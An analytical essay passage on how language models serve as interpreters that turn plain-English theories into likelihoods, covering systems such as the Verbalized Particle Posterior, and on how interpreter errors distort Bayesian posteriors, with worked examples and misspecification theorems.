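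P(h | d) = P(h and a | d) + P(h and not a | d)

Suppose that the data rule out the combination of h and a but fit every other combination equally well. In this special case, which Gershman takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens,

P(h | d) = P(h) · [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) · P(h)]

When a prediction fails, a hypothesis with a prior of 0.9, paired with an auxiliary assumption that has a probability of 0.5, falls only to 0.82. A hypothesis with a prior of 0.5, paired with an auxiliary at 0.9, falls to 0.09. The failure is equally clear in both cases, but the priors determine which assumption loses more probability. Gershman uses this result to argue that people who explain away contrary evidence may be reasoning correctly from strong prior beliefs.

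But it is often unclear where such priors could come from. *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* gives the example of how probable Newton's theory would be if there were seven planets, and argues that a purely subjective answer gives nobody else a reason to assign the blame in the same way. The paper also shows that we can sometimes do without these priors. Suppose a man tests positive for tuberculosis, and we don't know which of two companies made the test kit. One company's kit gives a positive result for 997 in 1,000 people with the disease and 2 in 1,000 without it, so a positive result favours tuberculosis by about 500 to 1. For the other company's kit the figures are 990 and 5, so the ratio is 198 to 1. The result supports the diagnosis whichever kit was used, so we can conclude this without giving either kit a prior.

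Under the 50% reading, which theory wins on the rain record depends on whether the observer missed any rain. It is useful to test whether the same theory wins under every reasonable background assumption, but someone has to list those assumptions.

Formal statistical models have a milder form of Duhem's problem. The formula for the rainy days also depends on assumptions that could be wrong, such as independence and a constant rate. But independence is visible in the formula, which multiplies the daily probabilities, and everyone who works it out gets the same likelihood. If the observer misses a third of the rainy days, a statistician can replace r with 2r/3, and others can check the change. When a theory is written as a sentence, the interpreter supplies the assumptions, usually without stating them, and may supply different ones on different occasions. An interpreter that has already seen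 the data might choose whatever assumptions make a theory fit. The calculation would then omit the prior on those assumptions, which should penalise far-fetched ones.

### Does there have to be an interpreter?

Even a formal model has to be connected to the world. In Scientist AI, English labels connect the causal models to what they describe. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) uses a separate set of definitions, which specify, for example, that a variable stands for rain tomorrow. Without these definitions, a formula still produces probabilities, but nobody can tell which measurements to compare those probabilities with.

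A theory written in natural language assigns no probabilities until something interprets it, but the interpreter does not have to exercise judgment. A group of meteorologists could agree that "often" means 30% of days, that days are independent, and that a rainy day is one on which the airport gauge collects at least 0.2 mm. A few lines of code could then score sentences like "It often rains here." People would have made all the interpretive choices in advance, and anyone could criticise them.

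A learned interpreter usually makes these choices for each new sentence, though a fixed rule could make them instead. A fixed rule handles only the sentences its designers anticipated, so using one gives up much of the reason for writing theories in ordinary language, which is that it can express new and unexpected ones.

Scientist AI has no separate step that translates a sentence into a precise claim, but its Predictor still interprets the sentence by assigning it a probability. The semantic anchoring that Bengio and colleagues expect should deal well with ambiguity, since the Predictor would soon be able to use records about the metro or the mayor to distinguish Montreal in Quebec from Montreal in Wisconsin. It helps less with vagueness. The Predictor can learn from people's words that drizzle is a light kind of rain, but not whether 0.1 mm of rain makes a day rainy, because the people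 who wrote the records never settled that.

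## How do systems get a likelihood from a sentence?

Researchers who evaluate sentences against data mostly let a language model decide how to interpret the sentences. Depending on the system, the model produces a prediction, a probability, or a judgment of whether a statement is true. In every case people also specify part of the calculation by hand, and that part can be wrong even if the model interprets every sentence correctly.

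### Scoring a theory's predictions

The Verbalized Particle Posterior of Zhang and colleagues scores each plain-English rule by its predictions. In the task called sum parity, each input is a list of four whole numbers, and the correct label is 1 if they add up to an even number and 0 if they don't. If the language model, applying a candidate rule t, gets c labels right and w labels wrong, then

P(data | t) = 0.95^c · 0.05^w

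so turning one wrong label into a right one multiplies the likelihood by 19.

The model interprets a rule by applying it to the input and producing a label. It never gives a probability. Zhang and colleagues chose the 5% error rate themselves so that a single mistake would not reduce a text's likelihood to zero. They use the same rate for every text.

This works for rules that determine the answer, such as sum parity, but not for theories about chance. Given the text "The coin lands heads four times in five", a model that must predict a single outcome will presumably predict heads every time, and the formula turns that into a 95% chance of heads. Given "The coin is fair", it might also predict heads every time. The two texts would then have the same likelihood for any sequence of tosses.

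For numerical predictions the formula is

log P(data | t) = −½ · [sum of (observed value − predicted value)²]

up to a constant. A prediction that is off by 1 multiplies the likelihood by 0.61, and one that is off by 3 multiplies it by 0.01. This amounts to assuming that the data scatter around the theory with a standard deviation of 1. In the task of fitting a sine curve the actual scatter is 0.01. A text whose predictions are all off by 0.1 therefore loses only half a percent of its likelihood with each data point, when a single point should practically rule it out.

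The system also needs texts to score. It keeps ten of them, called *particles*, which the language model writes after seeing a few examples. Zhang and colleagues treat these as samples from the prior, although the model has already seen some of the data by then. One version of the system goes through the 100 training examples twice, in batches of ten. For each particle, the model applies the text to the batch, looks at the mistakes, and writes a revised text t′. A standard method called Metropolis–Hastings would accept the revision with probability

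min(1, [P(D | t′) · P(t′) · g(t | t′)] / [P(D | t) · P(t) · g(t′ | t)])

where g(t′ | t) is the probability of proposing t′ when the current text is t. Zhang and colleagues keep only the likelihoods P(D | t′) and P(D | t), calculated on the batch of ten. They drop the priors and the proposal probabilities because they cannot calculate how probable a language model is to write a given text.

Those terms would cancel if the model drew each proposal from the prior without looking at the current text. But it writes each revision in response to the current text's mistakes, and the same ten examples are then used to decide whether to accept it. Unlike the 2^(−L(t)) prior, the acceptance step does not penalise long texts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to the posterior but not exact.

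The other version weights each text by its likelihood on the 40 most recent examples. When a few texts have most of the weight, it copies them and discards those with low weights, and the model then rewrites all ten. In the published pseudocode, the last rewrite comes after the last weighting, so the final weights were computed for the previous drafts.

Even with these shortcuts, the weighting helped. Zhang and colleagues tested the system with Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024, on seven small synthetic tasks, each with 100 training examples and three random seeds. On sum parity, the weighted version got 100% of test labels right with every seed, while an unweighted vote among five independent runs of an earlier method got 67.2% on average. At least one of the five runs had found the right rule each time, but the runs with wrong rules outvoted it. On polynomial fitting, the weighted version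 had a mean squared error of 3.10, compared with 74.77 for a single run of the earlier method. The unweighted vote did slightly better on one task, separating two clusters of points, with 99.2% against 98.3%.

The final texts for sum parity included several paraphrases of the same rule, all with the same likelihood, so the highest weight of any single text was only 0.111 even though the system had found the rule. Measuring how strongly the data support the rule requires adding up the weights of all its paraphrases, and deciding which texts are paraphrases requires further interpretation.

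### When the model knows the rule but gets the answer wrong

Zhang and colleagues concede that weak arithmetic makes their system better suited to classification and rule discovery than to precise numerical prediction. The problem comes from the method they built on, which Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024), in *Verbalized Machine Learning*, introduced. There, Llama-3-70B calculated sin(x) accurately only for x between about −2 and 2, so a text with exactly the right formula still produced wrong predictions. The wording mattered too. GPT-4o was more accurate when the text described the sine function in words than when it gave the formula. (Some systems avoid this by having a program do the calculation. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, for instance, pairs each description with Python code and takes the likelihood from the code.)

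Another of their experiments shows how much such errors could affect a posterior. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, learned instructions for solving variants of a school maths problem. After one revision the instructions already contained the correct method, but the model got only about 91% of the test problems right. A later version stressed checking the calculations, and accuracy rose to 96%. If the likelihood assumes a 5% error rate, five more correct answers out of 100 would favour the later version by a factor of 19⁵, or about 2.5 million. Both versions contain the correct method, so nearly all of that advantage comes from how reliably the model carries it out.

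Vague texts cause a different problem. Xiao and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B a text saying that the output is a straight-line function of the input, with a slope between 2 and 4 and an intercept between 3 and 5. The model tended to use the midpoints, a slope of 3 and an intercept of 4. Suppose the true slope is 3.9 and the true intercept is 4.9. For an input of 2, the correct output is 12.7, but the model predicts 10, and the squared-error formula multiplies the likelihood by 0.026. The text is true, but it gets the score of a much more specific, false text. A Bayesian would instead average the likelihood over the lines that the text allows.

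Rewording had little effect on the accuracy of the model's predictions when the content was simple and exact. Xiao and colleagues expressed a single linear equation in six ways, including a poem and a translation into Literary Chinese. The predictions were accurate on average for all six, but varied slightly more for the poem and the Chinese.

A system can also limit the model to yes-or-no answers and calculate everything else. In the method that Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, propose, a theory of a collection of texts is a list of short descriptions, such as "is sports-related", each with a numerical weight. A language model judges whether each description is true of each text. The probability of a text x is then

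P(x | descriptions, weights) ∝ exp(sum of the weights of the descriptions true of x)

If the description "is sports-related" has a weight of 3, a text about sports is e³ (about 20) times as probable as an otherwise similar text that is not about sports. People chose the exponential formula, and an algorithm fits the weights to the data. The model interprets only the descriptions, so a reader can check its judgments one text at a time.

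### Getting a probability from the model

Language models assign probabilities to the next piece of text. *LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) uses these to get probabilities for measurements. The probability that a value lies between 1.0 and 1.1 is the product of the probabilities that the model writes "1", then a decimal point, then "0". Dividing this product by the width of the interval gives a probability density.

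Text placed before the data changes these probabilities. Given the same two data points, Llama-3-70B put about half its probability below zero when the prompt described January temperatures in Montreal, and moved that half above zero when the prompt described May. It also reproduced the seasonal pattern of rainfall in San Diego, although its median forecast stayed too close to the two values it was given.

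This method is closer to the q(x | t) in the posterior formula than scored predictions are, because the model supplies the spread of the data as well as the central value. Requeima and colleagues used text as background information, not as competing theories, but one could put the same numbers into Bayes' rule. Nobody has to choose an error rate, though people still choose the number of decimal places, the punctuation between values, and the order of the data.

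If the model predicts several values in turn, each given the earlier ones, the probability of the whole set may depend on their order, which should not happen when order carries no information. Predicting each value separately avoids this problem but ignores how the values depend on each other. Requeima and colleagues got better forecasts by predicting in turn, and the order made little difference in their tests.

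A system can also ask a model directly how probable a claim is. *Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2026) splits a claim into parts, and GPT-4o scores each part from 0 to 100 using a written rubric. It starts with a score based on a general description of the situation and adjusts it after each piece of evidence. In one example, the claim is that the Webb space telescope's primary camera will capture its first photons. The score is 30% after evidence that a video shows an Ariane rocket, 70% after evidence that the telescope appears in its deployed form, and 80% after evidence that the telescope's name is on the rocket.

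These scores are the model's posteriors, not likelihoods. Dividing the odds after a piece of evidence by the odds before it gives the implied likelihood ratio. For the step from 70% to 80%, this is (0.8 / 0.2) / (0.7 / 0.3), or about 1.7, which implies that the name on the rocket is about 1.7 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The system never asks the model for this ratio, so a reader can't tell whether the model would give the same figure if asked.

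The system scores the whole claim by multiplying the probability of one part by the probability of the other given the first. Sanders and Van Durme found that this penalises answers with more parts, so on questions about television shows they averaged the scores instead, or had GPT-4o choose an answer after seeing the scores. These methods may well select better answers, but an average isn't the probability that all the parts are true, which should fall as a claim adds parts that could be false.

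They also compared the scores with human judgments of 3,600 ambiguous images. The step-by-step scores matched those judgments better than scores from a single prompt did. This is some evidence that the model interprets the claims as people do, although the match could also come from shared background beliefs.

Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, ask a language model for probabilities in words. They study AutoDiscovery, a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them with Python programs. Before a test, the model chooses several times among five verdicts from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The researchers score these 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and average the scores. After the test, the model sees the result and chooses again. If the average changes by at least 0.3, the result counts as a surprise,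 and the system looks for hypotheses that produce surprises.

The researchers chose the five values and the threshold. If every verdict moves from "uncertain" to "maybe true", the change is 0.25 and does not count as a surprise. It would count if they had assigned "maybe true" a value of 0.8. The program's result is evidence, but the system does not use a likelihood to calculate the new probability from it, because the model outputs a belief both before and after it receives the result.

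The model's prior belief in a hypothesis also depends on what else is in the prompt. When Agarwal and colleagues showed GPT-5-mini the 25 most similar earlier findings, the number of surprises fell by about 37%. This is reasonable, since earlier findings are evidence about later hypotheses. But it means the same hypothesis can get different priors in different prompts, even if the model interprets it the same way.

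### The model as part of a logic

In formal logic, an *interpretation* is a function that assigns truth values to *atomic* statements, which are those without words like "and", "not" or "every". Fixed rules then determine the truth of more complicated statements. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use a language model as that function. They prompt the model once to verify each atomic statement and once to refute it. The model may do one, both or neither. It did neither for the statement that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered America.

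One system uses a logic in which a contradiction does not make every statement provable, so a statement that the language model both verifies and refutes does not invalidate the rest of the reasoning. Using a language model in this way provably preserves *soundness* (every conclusion that the rules allow follows from the premises) and *completeness* (the rules can reach every conclusion that follows). The system stores the model's first result for each statement so that its answers don't change during a proof.

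The soundness theorem covers only the steps from atomic statements to conclusions. The model does all its interpreting before those steps, so the theorem does not require the model's answers to be right. It would hold even if the model answered at random, as long as the system stored the answers.

Allen and colleagues tested six models on 400 items from each of two collections of factual questions. The three larger models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave a clear verdict on about 59% of the items, either verifying or refuting the answer. They did both for about 30% and neither for about 11%. On the items with clear verdicts, the models' F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, were 0.70 for one collection and 0.74 for the other. When the researchers asked only whether each answer was true, the scores over all items were 0.63 and 0.66. Newer models would probably do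 better, but the contradictory verdicts are still useful because a single true-or-false question would have hidden them.

Verdicts don't give a likelihood on their own. Someone comparing two theories would have to work out what each implies, check those implications against the model's verdicts, and decide how much each mismatch counts. That last step requires an error rate like the one Zhang and colleagues chose by hand.

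### Was the theory wrong, or the interpreter?

When one of these systems assigns a very low likelihood to a theory, the theory may be false, or the model may have misread the text or applied it badly. Telling these apart requires knowing what the text implies without relying on the same model. This is easy for sum parity, because anyone can add four numbers and check the model's label, but no one can derive the correct spread of January temperatures in Montreal from the words of a prompt alone.

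| System | What the model supplies | What people fix | Can one trace a wrong number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | one prediction per input | the error rate or the assumed scatter | yes, if someone else can apply the rule |
| Zhong and colleagues | a yes or no for each description | the formula | yes, by checking individual judgments |
| Requeima and colleagues | probabilities of digits | format, precision and order | rarely, since most texts fix no exact distribution |
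| Sanders and Van Durme | a score after each piece of evidence | the rubric and how to combine scores | partly, since one can find the step but not separate reading from belief |
| Agarwal and colleagues | one of five verdicts, before and after a test | the value of each verdict | partly, since one can check the program but not the belief |
| Allen and colleagues | whether it can verify or refute a statement | the rules of the logic | to a single statement, but not to its wording or the model's knowledge |

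Systems are easiest to check when the model makes only simple judgments. It is easy to verify a yes-or-no answer about whether a message concerns sports. A probability for a whole claim is harder to check because it combines the model's interpretation of the words with its prior assumptions about the subject. However, simple judgments also limit which theories a system can represent. For example, a theory about how an epidemic spreads is hard to express as a list of yes-or-no descriptions.

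One might hope to avoid the question by testing on *held-out* data, examples that the system did not use to choose its text. Such a test is valuable, because it shows whether the predictions hold up on new cases. But it tests the text and the interpreter together. Suppose a rule, properly applied, gives the right label in a fraction a of cases, and the model applies it properly in a fraction b. With two possible labels and independent errors,

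accuracy = a · b + (1 − a) · (1 − b)

The second term covers cases where a wrong rule, applied wrongly, gives the right label. An accuracy of 91% could come from a perfect rule that the model applies correctly 91% of the time, or from a rule that is right 91% of the time and that the model always applies correctly. More test data would make the 91% estimate more precise but would not distinguish between these two explanations.

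In one of the single runs that Zhang and colleagues list for sum parity, accuracy was exactly 0%. Guessing would give about 50%, so ignorance alone does not explain the result. The accuracy figure is consistent with three explanations: the text had the labels reversed, the model reversed them when applying a correct text, or the scoring program could not read the format of the answers.

A false text can even outperform a true one. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) examines a prompt that did unusually well on logic puzzles whose possible answers were yes, no and unknown. Much of its success came from an instruction never to answer "unknown", even though that is sometimes the correct answer. The false instruction compensated for a fault in the model interpreting it. With more accurate instructions, the model often stopped too early and answered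 "unknown", and its accuracy fell.

Good held-out accuracy may be all a forecaster needs if the same model will keep applying the text to similar cases. It is not enough if a person reads the text to learn how the world works, or if another model has to apply it. Studies of *prompt optimization*, the automatic search for instructions that raise a model's score, show how much an instruction's effect can depend on the model. This evidence is indirect, because such instructions are usually advice on a task rather than theories about the world.

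*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on other models, using the same chess puzzles. Some transferred well, and one tuned for a weaker model raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%. But the prompt that most helped the model it was tuned for made five of the seven other models perform worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) ran a similar test on 400 items about whether one statement follows from another, and found that prompts optimized for one model lowered other models' accuracy by 1.4% on average.

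*Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes prompts that are irrelevant to the task but work for one model on one benchmark, and mostly fail elsewhere. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows an optimized image-recognition prompt for pugs that is a string of unrelated words, fragments and heart symbols. It works as a code for one particular model, and a reader could learn nothing about pugs from it. The same paper suggests that prompts transfer better when they stay close to fluent language. If a theory text works only with the model that selected it, its score probably comes from that model's quirks, so it is useful to test the text with several different models. This test would still miss a misreading that all the models share.

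## What happens to the posterior when the interpreter misreads theories?

Bayes' rule uses only the interpreter's probabilities q(x | t), so it cannot distinguish a good theory text from a faulty one from which the interpreter still predicts well. A test on held-out data has the same limitation.

Suppose an interpreter swaps the two coin texts. It gives heads an 80% chance under "The coin is fair" and a 50% chance under "The coin lands heads four times in five". If the real coin lands heads 80% of the time and the texts have equal priors, the posterior concentrates on "The coin is fair" and the forecast approaches the correct 80% heads. Every forecast along the way is the same as with a perfect interpreter. Bayesian updating therefore operates on the effective hypothesis space, which is the set of distributions the interpreter assigns to the texts, and not on the texts' meanings.

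### Where the posterior settles

For two texts t and s, and data D made up of independent observations x₁ to xₙ,

log [P(t | D) / P(s | D)] = log [P(t) / P(s)] + sum over i of log [q(xᵢ | t) / q(xᵢ | s)]

Each observation adds one term to the sum. To find the average size of these terms, we need a measure of how far a distribution q lies from the true distribution P*. The usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

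D(P* ‖ q) = sum over x of P*(x) · log [P*(x) / q(x)]

It is zero if q matches P* and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to something that can happen, so if the interpreter wrongly assigns zero probability to an event under a true theory, observing that event once can eliminate the theory. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, and a lead of one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

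The average term in the sum is D(P* ‖ q(· | s)) − D(P* ‖ q(· | t)). The text whose assigned distribution is closer to the truth therefore gains, on average, a constant amount on the other with each observation. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.020 nats for the fair coin and 0.105 for the 80% coin. The difference, about 0.085 nats per toss, adds up to 8.45 nats over 100 tosses, which matches the fair coin's earlier lead of about 4,700 to one.

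With finitely many texts, this arithmetic is nearly a proof that the posterior concentrates on the closest text. Infinitely many texts require a more careful argument. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which may have more than one member. It also gave an example in which the posterior never converges within that set.

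Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates around the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth, provided that several conditions hold:

- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The smallest divergence is finite.
- The prior gives enough probability to hypotheses near the closest one.
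- The set of hypotheses is not too complex, in the sense that one can sort the more distant hypotheses into a limited number of groups and use the data to rule out each group as a whole.

The theorem also requires a technical condition on the ratios between the hypotheses' probabilities. None of the conditions depends on what the hypotheses mean, so the theorem applies to theory texts through the distributions the interpreter assigns to them.

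Several hypotheses can tie for closest. According to Kleijn and van der Vaart, this can happen when they differ only about outcomes that never occur in the data. The data then cannot distinguish them. Similarly, two theory texts might get identical probabilities for every action anyone has taken and differ only about an untried one. Their posterior odds would stay at the prior odds, however much data came in.

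Some errors in a likelihood do little harm. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that an analysis can recover the right average relationship between two quantities even if it wrongly assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that the stated uncertainty is less reliable. In their example, a statistician estimates an average, assuming that the measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the real figure is 3, an interval that should contain the average 95% of the time contains it about 49% of the time. If the real figure is 0.01, the interval is 100 times wider than necessary. An analysis that relies on a flawed interpreter could therefore find the right theory and still give far too much or too little uncertainty about its details.

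### How a true theory can lose by 130,000 to one

Suppose each case is a shop receipt, and its label is 1 if the customer paid more than $100, including a $5 delivery charge. The true theory text is "The label is 1 if the customer paid more than $100". The interpreter always leaves out the delivery charge, so it mislabels receipts with totals between $100 and $105, which make up 10% of the cases. A rival text, "The label is 1 if any item costs more than $60", is wrong about 6% of receipts, but the interpreter applies it without error because it involves no addition.

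Suppose also that the likelihood assumes a 5% error rate, as in the system that Zhang and colleagues built. Each extra error then costs

ln 0.95 − ln 0.05 = ln 19 ≈ 2.94 nats

After 100 receipts, the interpreter has made about 10 wrong predictions from the true text and about 6 from the rival. The expected gap in log likelihood is 4 × 2.94, or about 11.8 nats, so the odds are 19⁴, or roughly 130,000 to one, against the true theory. If the interpreter had applied the delivery charge, it would have made no errors with the true text, and the odds would have been 19⁶, or about 47 million to one, in favor of the true theory.

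In a small sample, the true theory can still come out ahead by chance. If the two texts' errors are unrelated, the true text is ahead after 100 receipts in about 12% of runs. After 1,000 receipts, it is ahead in fewer than one run in a thousand, and the expected gap of 40 errors gives odds of about 10⁵¹ to one against it. Because the problem is the interpreter's errors rather than a shortage of evidence, the extra receipts only measure more precisely how badly it applies the true text.

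Choosing a better error rate doesn't fix this. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford analyse the same way of turning a yes-or-no rule into a probability distribution. For any fixed error rate θ below one half, each mistake lowers the log-likelihood by ln(1 − θ) − ln θ compared with a correct prediction, so the rule with the fewest mistakes has the highest likelihood. They also let each rule have its own unknown error rate. If we set the rates to 10% for the true text and 6% for the rival, the rival is still favoured by about 18,000 to one after 100 receipts.

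The true theory loses because the interpreter misapplies it more often than the rival is wrong. If the interpreter instead gave the wrong answer on a random 10% of cases for both texts, the rival's error rate would be 14.8%, and the true text would win by more than a million to one. Random misreadings that are equally common for both theories slow learning, but the better theory still wins. We have little reason to expect equal rates, though, because some theories are harder to apply than others. An interpreter that makes more mistakes on complicated theories will shift the posterior towards simple ones, beyond any preference for them already in the prior.

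### Errors that averaging does not remove

Bayesian forecasts average over theories, which often cancels errors, but not errors that all the theories share. In the receipts example, the rival has over 99.999% of the posterior, so there is almost nothing to average. But suppose the posterior were spread evenly over nine texts, each giving the wrong label on 10% of receipts. A majority vote would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if all nine were wrong on the same receipts because the interpreter forgot the delivery charge.

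The same holds for probabilities. Suppose that the interpreter adds the same error b(x) to the probability that every text gives x, and let w(t) be the posterior weight of text t. Then

sum of w(t) · q(x | t) = sum of w(t) · p(x | t) + b(x)

because the weights add up to 1. The forecast keeps the whole error, whatever the weights are. In the Montreal example, if the interpreter takes "rain" to include snow in every theory about the weather, then averaging the theories gives a forecast for the wrong event.

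Shared errors are also hard to notice. When every text gives the same wrong label, every likelihood falls by the same factor, so the posterior odds don't change. Zhang and colleagues measure uncertainty by counting the test cases on which their texts disagree. In the sum-parity task, the texts in one version of their system disagreed on 29, 30 and 3 of the 60 test cases in three runs. In the other version, the texts agreed on every case and the answers were always right. But nine texts with the same delivery-charge error would also agree.

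### Worse than the closest text

Ordinary Bayesian inference can fail to find the closest distribution in the effective hypothesis space, although the posterior has found it in the cases so far. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) showed this with a simple curve-fitting problem in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*.

Grünwald and van Ommen generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, they drew x uniformly between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around zero. On tails, they put the point at exactly x = 0, y = 0. The best curve is a flat line at zero. The candidates were that line and polynomials of degree up to 50, and the simplest model had a substantial prior probability. Every candidate wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large at all values of x. The posterior gave more weight to curves that wiggled to fit the noise, even though the tails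 points lie exactly on the best line. In their experiments, it moved to more complex and worse models as the data grew. When they left out the points at zero, ordinary Bayesian inference did very well.

The cause is called *hypercompression*. Averaging many bad curves gives a forecast that is narrow at x = 0 and wider elsewhere. This forecast matches the real noise better than any single candidate can, so it gets a better logarithmic score than the flat line. The bad curves have high posterior probability because they forecast well together, even though each describes the data poorly.

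The guarantee that a Bayesian forecaster never does much worse than any hypothesis on its list still holds here, which is enough for someone who only wants good logarithmic scores. But anyone who uses the average curve to predict y, or reads the most likely hypotheses to learn about the world, will be misled. This failure is consistent with Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem, which requires conditions that rich sets of hypotheses may not satisfy. Grünwald and van Ommen's evidence comes from experiments with finite sets of models, so it strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the failure would persist with unlimited data and models.

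Grünwald and Langford proved that Bayesian inference over yes-or-no rules can fail permanently. In one of their constructions, the best rule is wrong 20% of the time, but the Bayesian classifier's error rate can approach 36% and stay there, however much data it gets. The construction has infinitely many bad rules, which are right on easy cases and no better than chance on hard ones. At any sample size, some bad rule has been right every time by chance, and its prior isn't low enough to offset this.

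This failure requires a prior that falls slowly, roughly as 1/k for the kth rule on the list. A prior that halves with every extra bit of text can fall about that slowly, because the number of possible texts doubles with every bit. The construction is artificial, but it shows that allowing infinitely many theory texts can create a problem that cannot occur with a finite list, such as a short list of formulas.

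### What a tempered likelihood repairs

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to *temper* the likelihood by raising it to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(t | D) ∝ P(t) · q(D | t)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. In the curve-fitting problem with 100 points, an η of about 0.4 gave good predictions. This works because, for a small enough η, the tempered posterior is mathematically the same as an ordinary posterior for a different set of hypotheses that does include the truth. The usual convergence results then apply, so the posterior settles on the original hypothesis closest to the truth.

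The right η depends on the unknown truth, so Grünwald and van Ommen choose it with SafeBayes, which goes through the data in order and tests how well a hypothesis drawn at random from the tempered posterior predicts the next point. It scores individual hypotheses because their averaged forecast can be excellent even when the hypotheses themselves are bad. In their experiments, SafeBayes did much better than ordinary Bayesian inference when the models were wrong, and hardly worse when they were right. The proof that it finds a suitable η covers only fairly restrictive cases, and its choice can depend on the order of the data.

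Tempering, which raises the likelihoods to a power η, changes how fast the odds move but does not correct a misreading, because the closest distribution stays the same. With η = 0.25, the odds against the true receipts text after 100 cases are 19 to one instead of 130,000 to one, but they reach 130,000 to one after 400 cases. The delay could be useful if someone uses it to check the interpreter.

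Grünwald and van Ommen's supplementary material lists other problems that tempering doesn't solve. The prior may give too little probability to the best hypotheses, or the closest hypothesis may not be the best for the purpose at hand. For example, the model that best predicts an average may be a poor guide to the median. If the aim is to understand a phenomenon, a very low η is mainly a sign that the model is wrong. Even this sign would probably not appear in the receipts example, because the ordinary posterior settles quickly on the rival and SafeBayes would be unlikely to lower η.

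### Texts that contain programs

Even if an interpreter misreads ordinary sentences, its effective hypothesis space can still include the truth, because a text can contain a program. Suppose the interpreter faithfully follows any text that begins "Run the following program and use the probabilities it prints". Then every distribution that a program can compute is assigned to some text. If the true distribution is computable, the effective hypothesis space includes it and is not strictly misspecified. This resembles the argument that Bengio and colleagues give for realizability, but it makes explicit what the interpreter has to do.

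The opening instruction makes the text longer and so lowers its prior, but only by a fixed factor. This follows from the *invariance theorem*, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that makes a computer U output x. For a suitable general-purpose computer U and any other computer V, there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

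K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

As with programming languages, c is the length of a translator, which here lets U run V's programs. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (2021) also states the result for functions.

The theorem does not cover every computer that can run all programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a machine that accepts its input only as a row of ones. A 20-digit binary number could then take about a million ones, so the extra length grows with the program instead of staying below a constant. An interpreter that needs each step of a program explained at great length might have a similar problem.

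The constant also matters in practice. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected that reasonable choices of computer would give lengths that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large. In the receipts example, a program that labels every receipt correctly gains about 0.18 nats on its rival per receipt. It needs about 1,200 receipts to catch up if its text is 300 bits longer than the rival's, and about 78,000 if its text is 20,000 bits longer.

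For a system that only predicts, this is only a temporary handicap. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence, changing the underlying computer changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. No such theorem holds for AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses actions, and a bad choice of computer can have drastic consequences for it. The prediction result is the relevant one for Scientist AI, since its designers want it to predict and not to act.

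The argument depends on the interpreter running programs of any length without mistakes. If it makes occasional errors, the distribution it assigns to a text is slightly wrong, and the truth may again be missing from the effective hypothesis space.

### When the winning text means something else

Even if the interpreter executed programs perfectly, the text with the highest posterior could still be false. Suppose the true rule is that the label is 1 if the customer paid more than $100, but a text says "The label is 1 if the customer paid more than $95". If the interpreter always leaves out the $5 delivery charge when it adds up a receipt, the two mistakes cancel and it labels every receipt correctly. It also labels every receipt correctly when given a text that contains the right program. The two texts therefore have the same likelihood on any data, and their posterior odds always equal their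 prior odds. If the program text is 300 bits longer, those odds favor the $95 text by 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, to one.

A true sentence could also fix the problem by including a reminder to add the delivery charge. But the reminder makes it longer than the $95 text, so its prior is lower. When several texts lead the interpreter to the right distribution, the prior favors the shortest one, whether or not it is true.

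The $95 text is a *compensating text*, which predicts well because its errors offset the interpreter's. The instruction never to answer "unknown", which improved one model's score on logic puzzles, worked in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues say an advantage of their system is that people can read the winning texts to see which explanations the data supported. Someone who read the $95 text would learn the wrong threshold. That person, or a model that accounts for the delivery charge, would mislabel receipts for between $95 and $100 when applying the text.

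LawZero argues that Scientist AI would penalise hidden meanings. The length prior alone does not penalise them, because it depends on the length of the text and not on the complexity of the interpreter's misreading. Predictive accuracy on similar receipts cannot reveal the problem either, because the $95 text predicts those receipts perfectly.

### Has the error moved or shrunk?

Writing theories in language can move misspecification from the list of hypotheses into the likelihood. This happens when some text would give the true distribution if the interpreter read it as intended, but no text gets that distribution from the actual interpreter. The 80% coin was an example, because the interpreter interpreted "four times in five" as 60%.

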